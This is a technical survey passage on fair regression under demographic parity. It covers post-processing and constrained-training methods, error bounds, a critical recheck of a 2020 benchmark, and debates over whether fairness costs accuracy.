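Because the predictions are rounded, these constraints cover every threshold, not only those on the grid. The tolerance $\varepsilon_s$, which can differ between groups, lets a developer accept partial parity.

The algorithm then alternates between raising the penalty on whichever constraints the current model violates and training an ordinary model with the adjusted penalties. The adjustment penalizes predictions above a grid point less for members of one group and more for members of another. After many rounds, the algorithm returns a random mixture of the models it has trained, so the same person could get different predictions on different occasions. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture's loss approaches the lowest that any fair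 mixture of models in the chosen class can achieve. The violations approach the permitted tolerance at a rate that depends on the size of each group.

The exact form of the method turns each person into 40 classification examples, which is slow for large data sets. Two faster versions give each person a single adjusted target and run an ordinary regression. They did about as well as the exact form on the smaller data sets. For least-squares tasks, the method did better than a linear model constrained to have zero correlation with the sensitive attribute. It reduced disparity on the law student data with little loss of accuracy, but the trade-off was more substantial on the data on crime in US communities. The authors suggest checking the quality of the data for each group when such a trade-off appears.

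The choice between the two approaches depends partly on what the developer can change. Post-processing works with a finished model, even one bought from a supplier, but the version by Chzhen and colleagues requires each person's group at prediction time. Training under constraints requires the group only during training, and it keeps the model within a chosen class, so a bank that has to explain its decisions can choose a mixture of linear models.

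In *Fair Regression via Plug-In Estimator and Recalibration* (2020), Chzhen, Denis and colleagues combine a grid of predicted values with post-processing. They give each grid value a bonus or penalty for each group, then assign each person the value with the best balance of accuracy and bonus. They choose the bonuses by solving a convex problem on records without outcomes. This controls total variation, which is stricter than the KS distance. A finer grid loses less accuracy to rounding but leaves fewer people from whom to estimate each bonus. With $N$ records without outcomes, they recommend about $N^{1/4}$ steps on each side of zero, which is only 10 when $N$ is 10,000.

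### What a finite sample adds

With enough data, the corrected predictor gets close to the best fair predictor $g^*$. It does not get close to $f^*$, because the price of parity remains however large the sample is. Chzhen and Schreuder combine the two sources of error in a lower bound. Let $\delta_n$ be the error that no method can avoid when it estimates $f^*$ from $n$ records in the least favourable case, without any fairness constraint. If a method reliably keeps at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the original unfairness $U(f^*)$, then in the least favourable case

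$$\mathbb{E}(f^*-\hat g)^2\;\ge\;\max\big\{\,\delta_n,\;(1-\sqrt{\alpha})^2\,U(f^*)\,\big\}.$$

For exact parity, $\alpha$ is zero and the second term is the full price.

They work out the bound for a linear model with $d$ features, $K$ groups that differ only in their intercepts, and noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The unavoidable estimation error is then roughly $\sigma^2(d+K)/n$, and they construct a predictor that attains the bound up to a constant factor. Suppose the noise has a variance of 400 and there are 20 features and two groups, so the estimation error is about $8{,}800/n$. If the price of parity is 50, the two terms are equal at 176 records. With 50 records the estimation error is 176, and the price is the smaller problem. With 10,000 records it is below 1, and collecting more data would hardly help. (These figures ignore constant factors, so they show orders of magnitude only.)

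The bound does not settle whether post-processing wastes data compared with training under constraints. Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, addresses that question by measuring error from $g^*$ instead of $f^*$, which removes the price and leaves only the error due to sampling. When each group's sample is in proportion to its weight, the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve satisfies, up to constants,

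$$\text{ordinary error}\;\le\;\text{fair error}\;\le\;\text{ordinary error}+\text{error in the correction}.$$

The ordinary error is the lowest achievable in regression without a fairness constraint, and the correction is the curve that converts each group's original predictions into fair ones. A post-processing method attains the upper bound. If the correction is easier to learn than the regression, the upper and lower bounds match, and no other method that achieves parity in the limit can improve on post-processing by more than a constant factor.

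The base regression usually has a larger error than the fairness correction, because the correction is a curve in one variable while the regression typically depends on many. Suppose both have the same modest degree of smoothness. By the standard rates, the squared error of the correction then shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$, and that of a regression on five features like $n^{-2/7}$. With 10,000 records, these are about 0.002 and 0.07, so a developer gains more by improving the base model than by refining the correction.

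Fukuchi's theorem applies only if the correction doesn't stretch or compress the difference between two predictions by more than a fixed factor. In the salary example, the correction doubles differences in A and shrinks them to two thirds in B, which is acceptable. The example with predictions between 49 and 51 violates the condition because the correction moves neighbouring predictions far apart. The theorem also assumes that the learner has no prior knowledge of how the groups differ. If an employer knew that the groups differed only in their intercepts, a method that used this knowledge might do better.

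Fukuchi presents the result as an improvement on the earlier bound by Chzhen and colleagues, and it does need weaker assumptions about the base model and the density. It is less clear that it also allows faster rates, as claimed. The earlier bound shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/2}$, but it applies to the average absolute error, and an absolute error of that size normally corresponds to a squared error of around $1/n$. Fukuchi acknowledges that the new method is also harder to compute, whereas the earlier one only requires sorting lists.

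### The 2020 benchmark

Chzhen and colleagues tested their method on five data sets in 2020. Communities and Crime (1,994 communities) and Law School (20,649 students) appeared in earlier sections. The other three contain grade averages from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, final grades for 649 pupils at two Portuguese schools (Student Performance), and data on 5,000 students at an Italian university. The sensitive attribute is race in the three American data sets and gender in the other two.

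They split each data set at random 30 times, using 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing, and averaged the test mean squared error (MSE) and KS distance over the splits. The base models were linear regression, kernel regression and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The table gives the results for random forests, with the MSE before the slash and the KS distance after it. The grid method's column comes from Chzhen and colleagues' paper on recalibration, which has the same figures for the uncorrected forest and Agarwal and colleagues' method.

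| Data set | No correction | Agarwal and colleagues | Grid method | Barycenter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.020 / 0.45 | 0.029 / 0.13 | 0.031 / 0.09 | 0.033 / 0.08 |
| Law School | 0.046 / 0.11 | 0.050 / 0.04 | 0.061 / 0.03 | 0.064 / 0.02 |
| Survey of Youth | 0.055 / 0.55 | 0.065 / 0.07 | 0.064 / 0.05 | 0.070 / 0.03 |
| Student Performance | 3.59 / 0.45 | 3.87 / 0.07 | 3.93 / 0.05 | 4.18 / 0.02 |
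| University | 1.31 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.02 | 1.41 / 0.02 | 1.49 / 0.01 |

The barycenter method has the lowest KS distance on every data set and also the highest error. Its error averages about 12 percent higher than that of Agarwal and colleagues' method, and its KS distance about 53 percent lower. Chzhen and colleagues conclude that the gain in fairness outweighs the loss of accuracy, but the two percentages are not comparable. Halving a KS distance of 0.02 counts as a 50 percent gain although few people would notice it, and the percentage rise in error depends on how noisy the outcomes are. The table shows several compromises between error and disparity, but it doesn't establish that one method is better at the same level of fairness. On the Survey of Youth, however, the grid method narrowly beats Agarwal and colleagues' method on both measures.

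The tuning procedure also favours low disparity. For each method, it kept every setting with a cross-validated error within 10 percent of the best, then selected the one with the lowest KS distance.

More recent experiments have used two of the data sets. Le Nhat and colleagues ran the barycenter method again in 2026, with smaller forests, and it again reduced the KS distance and raised the error. In the 2020 benchmark, the barycenter method multiplied the random forest's error by 1.65 on the crime data and by 1.39 on the law student data. Generali Lince and colleagues found factors of 1.64 and 1.03 for the aware correction of a linear regression. The base models and some details of the data differ, so the close match on the crime data is partly luck, but the gap on the law student data is harder to dismiss.

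### Checking the errors against the theory

The price formula gives a way to test such figures. If all predictions lie between 0 and 1, the difference between two people at equal ranks is at most 1, so its square is no larger than the difference itself, and $W_2^2\le W_1$. The area between the cumulative distributions, which equals W1, is at most 1 wide, and its height never exceeds the KS distance. For two groups, one of which makes up a share $p$ of the population, it follows that

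$$p(1-p)\,W_2^2\;\le\;p(1-p)\,\mathrm{KS}.$$

Le Nhat and colleagues count 1,701 non-white students among the 22,342 in their version of the Law School data, or 7.6 percent. The uncorrected forest has a KS distance of 0.11, so the limit is $0.076\times0.924\times0.11$, or about 0.008. The reported error rose by 0.018, from 0.046 to 0.064.

The increase could reach 0.008 only if the groups' cumulative distributions differed by the maximum amount at every threshold, and people at equal ranks had either the same prediction or predictions of 0 and 1. If all the predictions lay within a range of 0.5, which is more realistic for grades, the limit would be 0.002. The errors of the other base models also rose by more than their limits. The kernel model's error rose by 0.016, against a limit of 0.006, and the linear model's rose by 0.034, against a limit of 0.011.

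Chance is unlikely to explain the excess error, since the figures are averages over 30 splits and the excess appears with all three base models. The tuning rule could account for part of it. If the rule selected a setting with an error 10 percent higher than the best one's, the best setting would have had an error of about 0.058, still 0.012 above that of the uncorrected forest.

Sampling error in the correction is much too small. The training data would contain about 1,100 non-white students, with about 550 in each half of that group's sample. The typical error in a person's estimated rank is then about 0.017. If the predictions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, this would add about 0.0003 to the squared error for non-white students, and far less for the rest. The base model might also be less accurate if some of its training data was set aside for the correction, but a forest trained on half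 of 14,000 students should not be much less accurate than one trained on all of them.

A further possibility is that the forest was a poor approximation to $f^*$. For any base model $\hat f$ and corrected predictor $\hat g$,

$$\mathbb{E}(Y-\hat g)^2-\mathbb{E}(Y-\hat f)^2=\mathbb{E}(\hat f-\hat g)^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f)(\hat f-\hat g)\big].$$

The limit of 0.008 applies to the first term on the right, apart from sampling error. The second term is zero if $\hat f$ equals $f^*$, but it can be positive if the forest understates the gap between the groups, because the correction then moves predictions further from the truth. The forest would have to understate the gap in average grades between white and non-white students by about two thirds of the grading scale to account for the missing 0.010.

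The check also depends on the group sizes and the scale being right. The students in the benchmark are not exactly those Le Nhat and colleagues counted, and a larger non-white share would raise the limit. That share would have to be about 21 percent to allow a rise of 0.018.

The grade scale looks like the weakest assumption. Chzhen and colleagues say that they rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1, yet their uncorrected linear model has an MSE of 0.107. Outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of only 0.083, so predicting the average for everybody would give a lower error unless the grades were more spread out than that, and grades usually cluster. On a wider scale, this variance would grow with the square of the width, and a width of about 1.5 would be enough to resolve the discrepancy. On the four-point scale common in American universities, the linear model's typical error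 would be a third of a grade point, which is unremarkable. Whatever the cause, the rise from 0.046 to 0.064 should not be cited as a measure of how much accuracy is lost by imposing parity on predictions for law students.

The crime data pass a similar test. The average crime rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.35 in 970 communities and 0.13 in the other 1,024. The groups are nearly equal in size, so closing the gap in averages alone adds $0.25\times0.22^2$, or about 0.012, to the error of $f^*$. The error rose by 0.013 for the forest, 0.010 for the kernel model and 0.008 for the linear model. The last two increases are below the theoretical minimum, which is possible because that minimum applies to $f^*$. If a base model exaggerates some differences between the groups, the correction removes part of its error along with the disparity.

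### Disparities smaller than chance would produce

Even a model that satisfies parity exactly in the population has a nonzero KS distance in a test set, because the two groups of test records are random samples. The approximation used earlier gives the average distance. The table assumes that the groups are equally large because the average is smallest in that case.

| Data set | Records in the test set | Expected KS under exact parity | Reported KS, corrected forest |
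|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 598 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Law School | 6,195 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Student Performance | 195 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| University | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

On Communities and Crime, the corrected forest is about as fair as the test set can measure. On the two datasets of European students, the reported distances are far below what an exactly fair model would produce. For Law School, the expected value would also be higher, about 0.04, if 7.6 percent of the students were non-white.

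Including the test records in the sample that determines the ranks can produce such low values, because the correction then evens out predictions for the same people used to measure the disparity. This can't be the whole explanation, because the method of Agarwal and colleagues does not use ranks and still has a distance of 0.07 for Student Performance. The calculation may also have differed from the definition in the paper, for example by checking only a few thresholds. The large reductions in disparity are credible either way, but the differences between 0.07, 0.05 and 0.02 mean little on a test set of 195 pupils.

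### The data behind the benchmark

Communities and Crime has no natural pair of groups, because its sensitive attribute is the percentage of Black residents. Chzhen and colleagues split the communities at a cutoff into groups of 970 and 1,024, while Le Nhat and colleagues use a slightly different cutoff that gives 962 and 1,032. Agarwal and colleagues instead group communities by whether most residents are white. Communities just above and just below a cutoff may be almost identical, but the correction ranks each within its own group and can give them quite different predictions. Parity between the two groups also does not rule out disparities within each, for instance between a community where 30 percent of residents are Black and one where 90 percent are.

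Equal distributions across communities do not imply equal distributions across their residents, because communities differ in size and most contain people of several races.

Law School has a related weakness, since combining all non-white students into one group allows large differences between, say, Black and Asian students to remain after the correction. The Survey of Youth supports only a hypothetical task, in which a company predicts applicants' grades without access to their academic scores. The University data are confidential, so outsiders cannot rerun that part of the benchmark.

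Four of the five tasks are about grades, and none concerns salaries, premiums or loans. An insurer or employer can estimate how much accuracy it would lose by enforcing parity if it uses group labels to compare the quantiles of its model's predictions across groups.

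## What the cost-of-fairness arguments show

The usual argument that fairness costs accuracy takes one line. Let $L(g)$ be the error of a predictor $g$. Every predictor that satisfies parity is also a member of the set of all predictors, so

$$\min_{g\ \text{fair}}L(g)\ \ge\ \min_{g}L(g).$$

The same is true of any constraint, even one that serves no purpose. For squared error, the left side is strictly larger whenever $f^*$ violates parity.

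The inequality compares the best possible predictors, not trained ones. A constraint can reduce overfitting, so a constrained model sometimes predicts new cases better than an unconstrained one. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) credits this point to earlier work on fair regression. Also, a higher $L$ is a real loss only if $L$ measures the right thing against the right outcomes, and most of the disagreement is about whether it does.

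### Three results from classification

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) examines rules for detaining defendants before trial. It values a rule by the violent crime it prevents, minus a fixed cost $c$ for each person detained. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk of violent crime is at least $c$. Under demographic parity, the best rule still detains the riskiest people in each group, but each group has its own threshold.

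"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimated the loss from fairness constraints using records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Every rule detained 30 percent of defendants overall. A single risk threshold for everyone would have detained 40 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white ones. The table compares the constrained rules with that single threshold. "Low-risk" refers to people whom the single threshold would have released.

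| Constraint | Low-risk share of detainees | Rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not offend | 14% | 7% |
| Parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

What determines the size of such a loss? Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, trace it to the overlap between two probabilities, that a person has a positive outcome, $\eta(x)$, and that the person belongs to a given group, $\bar\eta(x)$. Their best classifier accepts a person if

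$$\eta(x)>c+\lambda\,\big(\bar\eta(x)-\bar c\big),$$

where $c$ and $\bar c$ are fixed cut-offs and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the constraint. If the two probabilities rise and fall together, the correction reverses many decisions that were clear-cut. If they are unrelated, it reverses few.

In one of their examples, applicants have scores spread evenly from −1 to 1. Those above 0 are qualified, and those above some value $t$ belong to the sensitive group. With $t=0$, the qualified applicants are exactly the members of the group, and no classifier that satisfies exact parity has an error rate below 50 percent. With $t=0.5$, the lowest possible error rate under parity is about 17 percent, partly because the group is smaller.

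Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a limit that needs only the share of positive outcomes in each group. A classifier that accepts a share $r$ of a group with a share $b$ of positive outcomes must be wrong about at least $|r-b|$ of its members. Parity makes $r$ the same in both groups, so the two error rates add up to at least

$$|r-b_0|+|r-b_1|\ \ge\ |b_0-b_1| .$$

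They tested this on US census data from 1994, in which 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women earned at least $50,000. They trained a neural network against an adversary that predicted a person's sex, and varied the adversary's weight.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Men's plus women's error | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
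| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

Error rises as the gap closes in these results, which Zhao and Gordon read as support for their theory, but the theorem doesn't explain the rise. Under exact parity, the two groups' errors must add up to at least 19.7 percent. The uncorrected network's already added up to 27.5 percent, so the limit doesn't rule out a fair classifier with the same error. The trade-off is also uneven. Error rose by 0.9 points as five sixths of the gap closed, then by another 3.5 as the last 0.4 points closed.

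### From decisions to numbers

The one-line argument applies to regression unchanged, and the formula for the accuracy loss adds the exact amount. Zhao's later bound for regression, like the one for classification, gives only a minimum. Separate thresholds also carry over, because a single cut-off on a fair score selects the same people as separate cut-offs for each group on the original score. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that an earlier method, which converts values to within-group percentiles, is optimal only if it converts the risk score rather than the separate features. The same is true in regression, where the correction acts on $f^*$.

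In classification, Zhao and Gordon's limit vanishes when both groups have the same share of positive outcomes. In regression, demographic parity can still add error when the groups have equal averages, because their distributions may differ in spread and shape. Those differences account for half of the added error in the salary example. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had noticed a related problem with risk scores. They simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more people at the high end, and found that applying a single threshold to both meant detaining more people from that population.

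Small corrections toward parity also affect error differently in regression than in classification. A classifier has to reverse whole decisions, and if outcomes are certain, each reversal adds one error, so in Menon and Williamson's example the error rises linearly once the constraint begins to bind. Because a regression model can shift every prediction slightly, closing a tenth of the gap at every rank adds only a hundredth of the error that full parity would add, even if outcomes are certain. Percentages from Broward County or the census are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy an employer that predicts salaries would lose under parity.

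### Perfect predictors and careless ones

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made two objections to demographic parity that later papers often repeat. First, if outcomes differ between groups, parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Second, it allows a firm to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as the acceptance rates match. They add that this can happen without bad intent when a firm has little data on one group.

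They proposed equality of odds instead, along with a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires equal acceptance rates only among qualified people. A perfect predictor satisfies both. They compared the criteria on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, for a lender that profits from borrowers with at least an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8 percent, equality of odds 80.2 percent and demographic parity 69.8 percent. Under demographic parity, black borrowers who would not default qualified more easily than borrowers of other races who would not default, which reversed the original disparity.

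The objection about carelessness has a good answer if the firm also cares about accuracy because, as Xu and Strohmer pointed out, the most accurate fair rule picks the best candidates in every group. But the firm has to know who they are. If a model has learned so little about one group that it gives nearly all its members the same prediction, the most accurate fair rule based on its predictions chooses among them almost at random. An auditor who checks only for parity would miss this problem, but one who also compares the error within each group would find it.

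The objection that parity can rule out a perfect predictor is harder to dismiss. It applies to more cases in regression than in classification, because a perfect predictor violates parity even when the groups' outcomes have the same average but different spreads.

How bad that is depends on what the outcome measures. Hardt and colleagues think a perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory, because it represents what happened. That is plausible when the outcome is whether someone repaid a debt, but a salary is an employer's decision and may itself be unfair. Hardt and colleagues themselves advise choosing reliable target variables and warn that outcomes may be measured with bias.

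### Differences with legitimate causes

Another objection is that groups can differ for reasons nobody would call unfair, as when group A is younger than group B and pay rises with experience. The natural response is conditional parity, which requires equal distributions of predictions only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as experience.

Suppose groups A and B are equally large. Three quarters of A and a quarter of B are junior, and the rest are senior. Predicted salaries are 40 for juniors in A, 44 for juniors in B, 60 for seniors in A and 64 for seniors in B. The average prediction is 45 for A and 59 for B, a gap of 14.

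Conditional parity gives all juniors 41 and all seniors 63, the average at each level. This adds 3 to the mean squared error and leaves a gap of 11 between the groups, which comes entirely from experience. Full parity adds 74 (breaking ties at random), because it has to raise many juniors in A to the level of seniors in B.

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on which features count as legitimate. For the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and colleagues accepted only the number of prior convictions, and they point out that accepting every feature would leave no constraint. Even a sensible choice is open to dispute. If the police watch one group more closely, its members will have more convictions for the same behaviour. If employers used to turn away members of group A, the group's shorter work experience is partly a result of discrimination.

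*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* replaces the observed factor with a hidden one. In its main example, $V$ is a student's ability, $S$ is gender, and coursework reflects both. A prediction is counterfactually fair if changing the student's gender, with ability fixed and chance influences drawn afresh, would leave the distribution of predictions the same. Under the paper's assumptions, this is equivalent to demographic parity among students of equal ability. The most accurate such predictor is the familiar formula applied at each level $v$ of ability:

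$$g^*(x,s)=\sum_{s'}p_{s'}\,Q_{s'\mid v}\Big(F_{s\mid v}\big(f^*(x,s)\big)\Big).$$

A student's prediction now depends on their rank among students of the same gender and ability.

This only partly answers the objection, because the model assumes that ability has the same distribution in every group. Under that assumption, if predictions match across groups at every level of ability, their overall distributions match too. Counterfactual fairness in this form is therefore stricter than demographic parity and adds at least as much squared error. It stops a correction from treating a strong student and a weak one alike because they have the same rank, but it does not allow for groups to differ in ability. Conditional parity on experience does allow for group differences, because experience can be more common in one group.

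The method also requires a known way to calculate ability from a student's record, and it needs a lot of data because it estimates separate distributions at each level. The upper bound on remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as many students. The paper proves a matching lower bound on error, which suggests that another method would not do much better.

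### If the recorded outcomes are biased

All the losses so far are measured against recorded outcomes. If those outcomes are biased, a predictor can fit them less closely and still predict the true outcomes more accurately.

Suppose the employer really wants to know what each person's work is worth. Salaries match this worth in B but may not in A. The table gives the mean squared distance of three predictors from the true values, excluding noise, when the groups are equally large. As before, $z$ is the number of standard deviations above the group's mean.

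| True value of work in A | $f^*$ | Mean parity | Full parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60+15z$, the same as in B | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| $60+5z$, 10 more than the salary | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| $54+5z$, 4 more than the salary | 8 | 13 | 38 |
| $50+5z$, equal to the salary | 0 | 25 | 50 |

In the top row, the best fair predictor has half the error of $f^*$ when measured against the truth, although its error is 50 higher when measured against salaries. Some error remains because the correction mixes A's salaries, which are too low, into everyone's prediction. When A is 20 percent of the population, this mixing has less effect, and parity cuts the error from 40 to 8.

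In the second row, employers underpay everyone in group A by 10. This accounts for the whole difference in averages, but the difference in spread is real. Mean parity halves the error. Full parity also removes the real difference in spread, so its predictions are no closer to the truth than the original model's. If the underpayment is 4 instead of 10, both corrections increase the error.

A short calculation gives the general condition. Let $b$ be the amount by which the true value exceeds $f^*$ for a given person, and $m$ the amount by which the correction moves that person's prediction. The mean squared distance from the truth changes by

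$$\mathbb{E}(b-m)^2-\mathbb{E}\,b^2=\mathbb{E}\,m^2-2\,\mathbb{E}(bm).$$

The first term on the right is the added error measured against the records. Parity brings predictions closer to the truth only if the correction aligns with the bias closely enough for the second term to outweigh the first. If everyone in A is underpaid by the same amount, that amount must exceed 5 thousand for mean parity to improve accuracy and 10 thousand for full parity to do so. Evidence that salaries are biased against A is therefore not enough to show that parity improves accuracy.

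#### Evidence from simulations and double labels

Wick and colleagues argued for this reply using simulated classification data, where they knew both the true and the biased labels. Their main assumption was that true labels do not depend on group membership. They trained classifiers on the biased labels. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate on those labels, but they were more accurate on the true labels than a classifier with no fairness constraint, and this advantage grew with the amount of bias.

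They then dropped the assumption and treated recorded reoffending in the Broward County records as the truth. As in the salary table, fairness reduced accuracy at first and improved it only once they had added enough bias to the labels.

Bias can come from the selection of training data as well as from its labels. When the sample included too few successful members of one group, Wick and colleagues found that ordinary fairness methods overcorrected. Their own method, which enforces parity on a large set of unlabelled records, stayed close to parity throughout. In NeurIPS's published reviews of their paper, *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), an anonymous reviewer objected that the method assumes the unlabelled data are fair. *How to be fair?* (2024) revisited these experiments and concluded that reweighing, which gives some training records more weight than others, corrects biased selection but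 not biased labels. Wick and colleagues, however, had listed reweighing among the methods that failed under biased selection. A developer who doesn't know which kind of bias is present can't safely choose a remedy from either work.

Few real data sets have both biased and unbiased labels. *ABCFair* (2024) uses one, on school performance. As models trained on the biased labels became fairer, their accuracy fell when tested against the biased labels but rose when tested against the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-offs on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This is the best evidence here that the effect described in the reply is real, though it comes from one data set and a yes-or-no task.

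Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, are often cited alongside Wick and colleagues, but they place the bias in the features. They assume that the labels are correct and that the features, such as test scores, are noisier for a disadvantaged group. They prove that there are always ideal data distributions for which a fair classifier is also the most accurate. The proof concerns equal opportunity, and they expect the reasoning to extend to demographic parity.

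In regression, such a result is easy to get. If outcomes equaled the fair prediction plus noise, the fair predictor would be the best unconstrained one. But the same construction works for any predictor, including a discriminatory one, so the existence of ideal data is no reason to think real data resemble them. Dutta and colleagues have a more practical result about when collecting more features improves accuracy and so eases the trade-off. For demographic parity the benefit is mixed, because more features reduce the fair predictor's error but can increase its distance from $f^*$.

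### Small losses, and losses that matter

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), by Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, reports that the trade-off was very small in policy problems and challenges the belief that there must be one. This is consistent with the one-line argument, which shows only that the loss is at least zero, but it is evidence against assuming a large loss by default.

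A measured loss in accuracy may be small because the groups are similar, the correction is partial, the outcomes are noisy or the model is weak. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, prove that, in many settings, a score violates parity more strongly the closer it comes to the best possible score. A firm that loses little accuracy to parity today may therefore lose more after improving its model.

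Squared error can also be the wrong measure of loss. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted crimes and detentions, while Hardt and colleagues measured a lender's profit, treating a bad loan as about 4.6 times as costly as a missed good one. Neither measure changes in proportion to squared error.

Suppose market salaries do measure people's value to an employer, and an employer is hiring from equal numbers of A and B. If the employer wants the top 10 percent, ranking everyone by $f^*$ produces hires almost entirely from B, with an average value of 81.0 thousand. Taking the top 10 percent of each group lowers the average to 72.6 thousand. If the employer instead hires all but the bottom 10 percent, the average is 56.97 thousand without parity and 56.95 thousand with it, because the two groups are similar near that cut-off. Parity adds 50 to the squared error in both cases, but the loss per hire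 is 8.4 thousand in the first and only 0.02 thousand in the second.

Parity may also have effects beyond the employer's loss. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their measure "immediate utility" because it leaves out a rule's long-term effects on society. Those effects could favour parity, for instance if seeing more people from A in senior jobs encourages others to train for such jobs, or they could count against it. Neither a test set nor the formula for the accuracy loss measures them.

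### Levelling down

Parity constrains the difference between groups, so it can be met by making the better-off group worse off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) illustrates this for equal opportunity. Among qualified people, the gap in average welfare between two groups is the gap in their acceptance rates multiplied by the value of acceptance to them. The welfare gap is therefore zero whether a bank accepts all qualified applicants or none.

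The objection to demographic parity is strongest when stated in terms of accuracy. An aware $f^*$ is already the most accurate predictor for each group separately, so no correction can make predictions more accurate for either group, judged by recorded outcomes. In the salary example, the correction raises the mean squared error by 50 in both groups. For the census experiment, the figures Zhao and Gordon report imply that, with a weight of 5 on the adversary, the error rate rose from about 19.5 to 20 percent for men and from 8 to 9.5 percent for women. Hardt and colleagues found that equality of odds also lowers accuracy, classifying everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to classify, and makes it slightly harder for reliable borrowers of every race to get a loan.

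Whether this is a serious complaint depends on what people get from a prediction. A job applicant wants a higher salary, not a more accurate estimate of it. If benefit is measured by salary, the best fair predictor doesn't level down, since total pay stays the same. A patient benefits from an accurate estimate of risk, and an error in either direction can lead to the wrong treatment. In the medical case, the correction may therefore leave both groups worse off and nobody better off. The tutoring software that Hounzinhin and colleagues discuss is similar to the medical case.

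An employer who objects to lowering anyone's salary can satisfy parity by levelling up, which means giving everyone the higher of the two groups' predictions at their rank. With equal groups, this adds 100 to the mean squared error instead of 50 and raises average pay by about 5.8 thousand, or a little over 10 percent. Levelling down therefore comes from combining parity with a fixed budget or with a rule that minimises error, not from parity alone.

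### Which premises data can test

The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because they rely on different premises, and an employer or a regulator can check only some of those premises.

| Premise | Who relies on it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| $f^*$ has different distributions in the groups | Anyone who says parity reduces accuracy | Predictions from a good model, with group labels |
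| Recorded outcomes are right | Critics who cite the added error | A second measure of the outcome, from another source |
| True outcomes do not depend on the group | Wick and colleagues | Unbiased outcomes for a sample of each group |
| A factor is a legitimate cause of the gap | Supporters of conditional parity | Data show how much of the gap it explains, but not whether it is legitimate |
| Squared error reflects the real loss | Anyone who quotes mean squared error | The decision-maker's own costs, applied to the resulting decisions |

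Hardt and colleagues show that data on outcomes, group membership and scores are not always enough to judge whether a score is fair. They describe two lending scenarios. In one, group membership itself affects whether people repay, and the best credit score uses it directly. In the other, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups, and the best score is simply wealth. Many people would find the score unfair in one case and acceptable in the other. But they choose the numbers so that outcomes, groups and scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so no test based on those three quantities can tell them apart. Adding the features doesn't help without some assumption about what causes what.

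The choice of fairness criterion has the same difficulty. del Barrio and colleagues recommend demographic parity when the features are biased, and equality of odds when past decisions are biased. But in the second case they assume that a given recorded outcome implies the same range of fair outcomes in every group. That assumption fails if group A is systematically underpaid, because a salary of 50 in A may stand for work worth 60. Equality of odds would compare people with the same recorded salary, so it would carry the underpayment into the comparison. Wick and colleagues give a similar warning about every criterion that uses error rates.

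An employer cannot tell from salaries alone whether A's work is worth 50 or 60 thousand on average, because every row of the table of true values is consistent with the same payroll. The employer would also need a measure of output that does not depend on the managers who set the pay, such as sales or completed repairs, for people at many ranks in both groups. The employer could then use the averages to check for underpayment and the spread to check whether full parity corrects it or overshoots.
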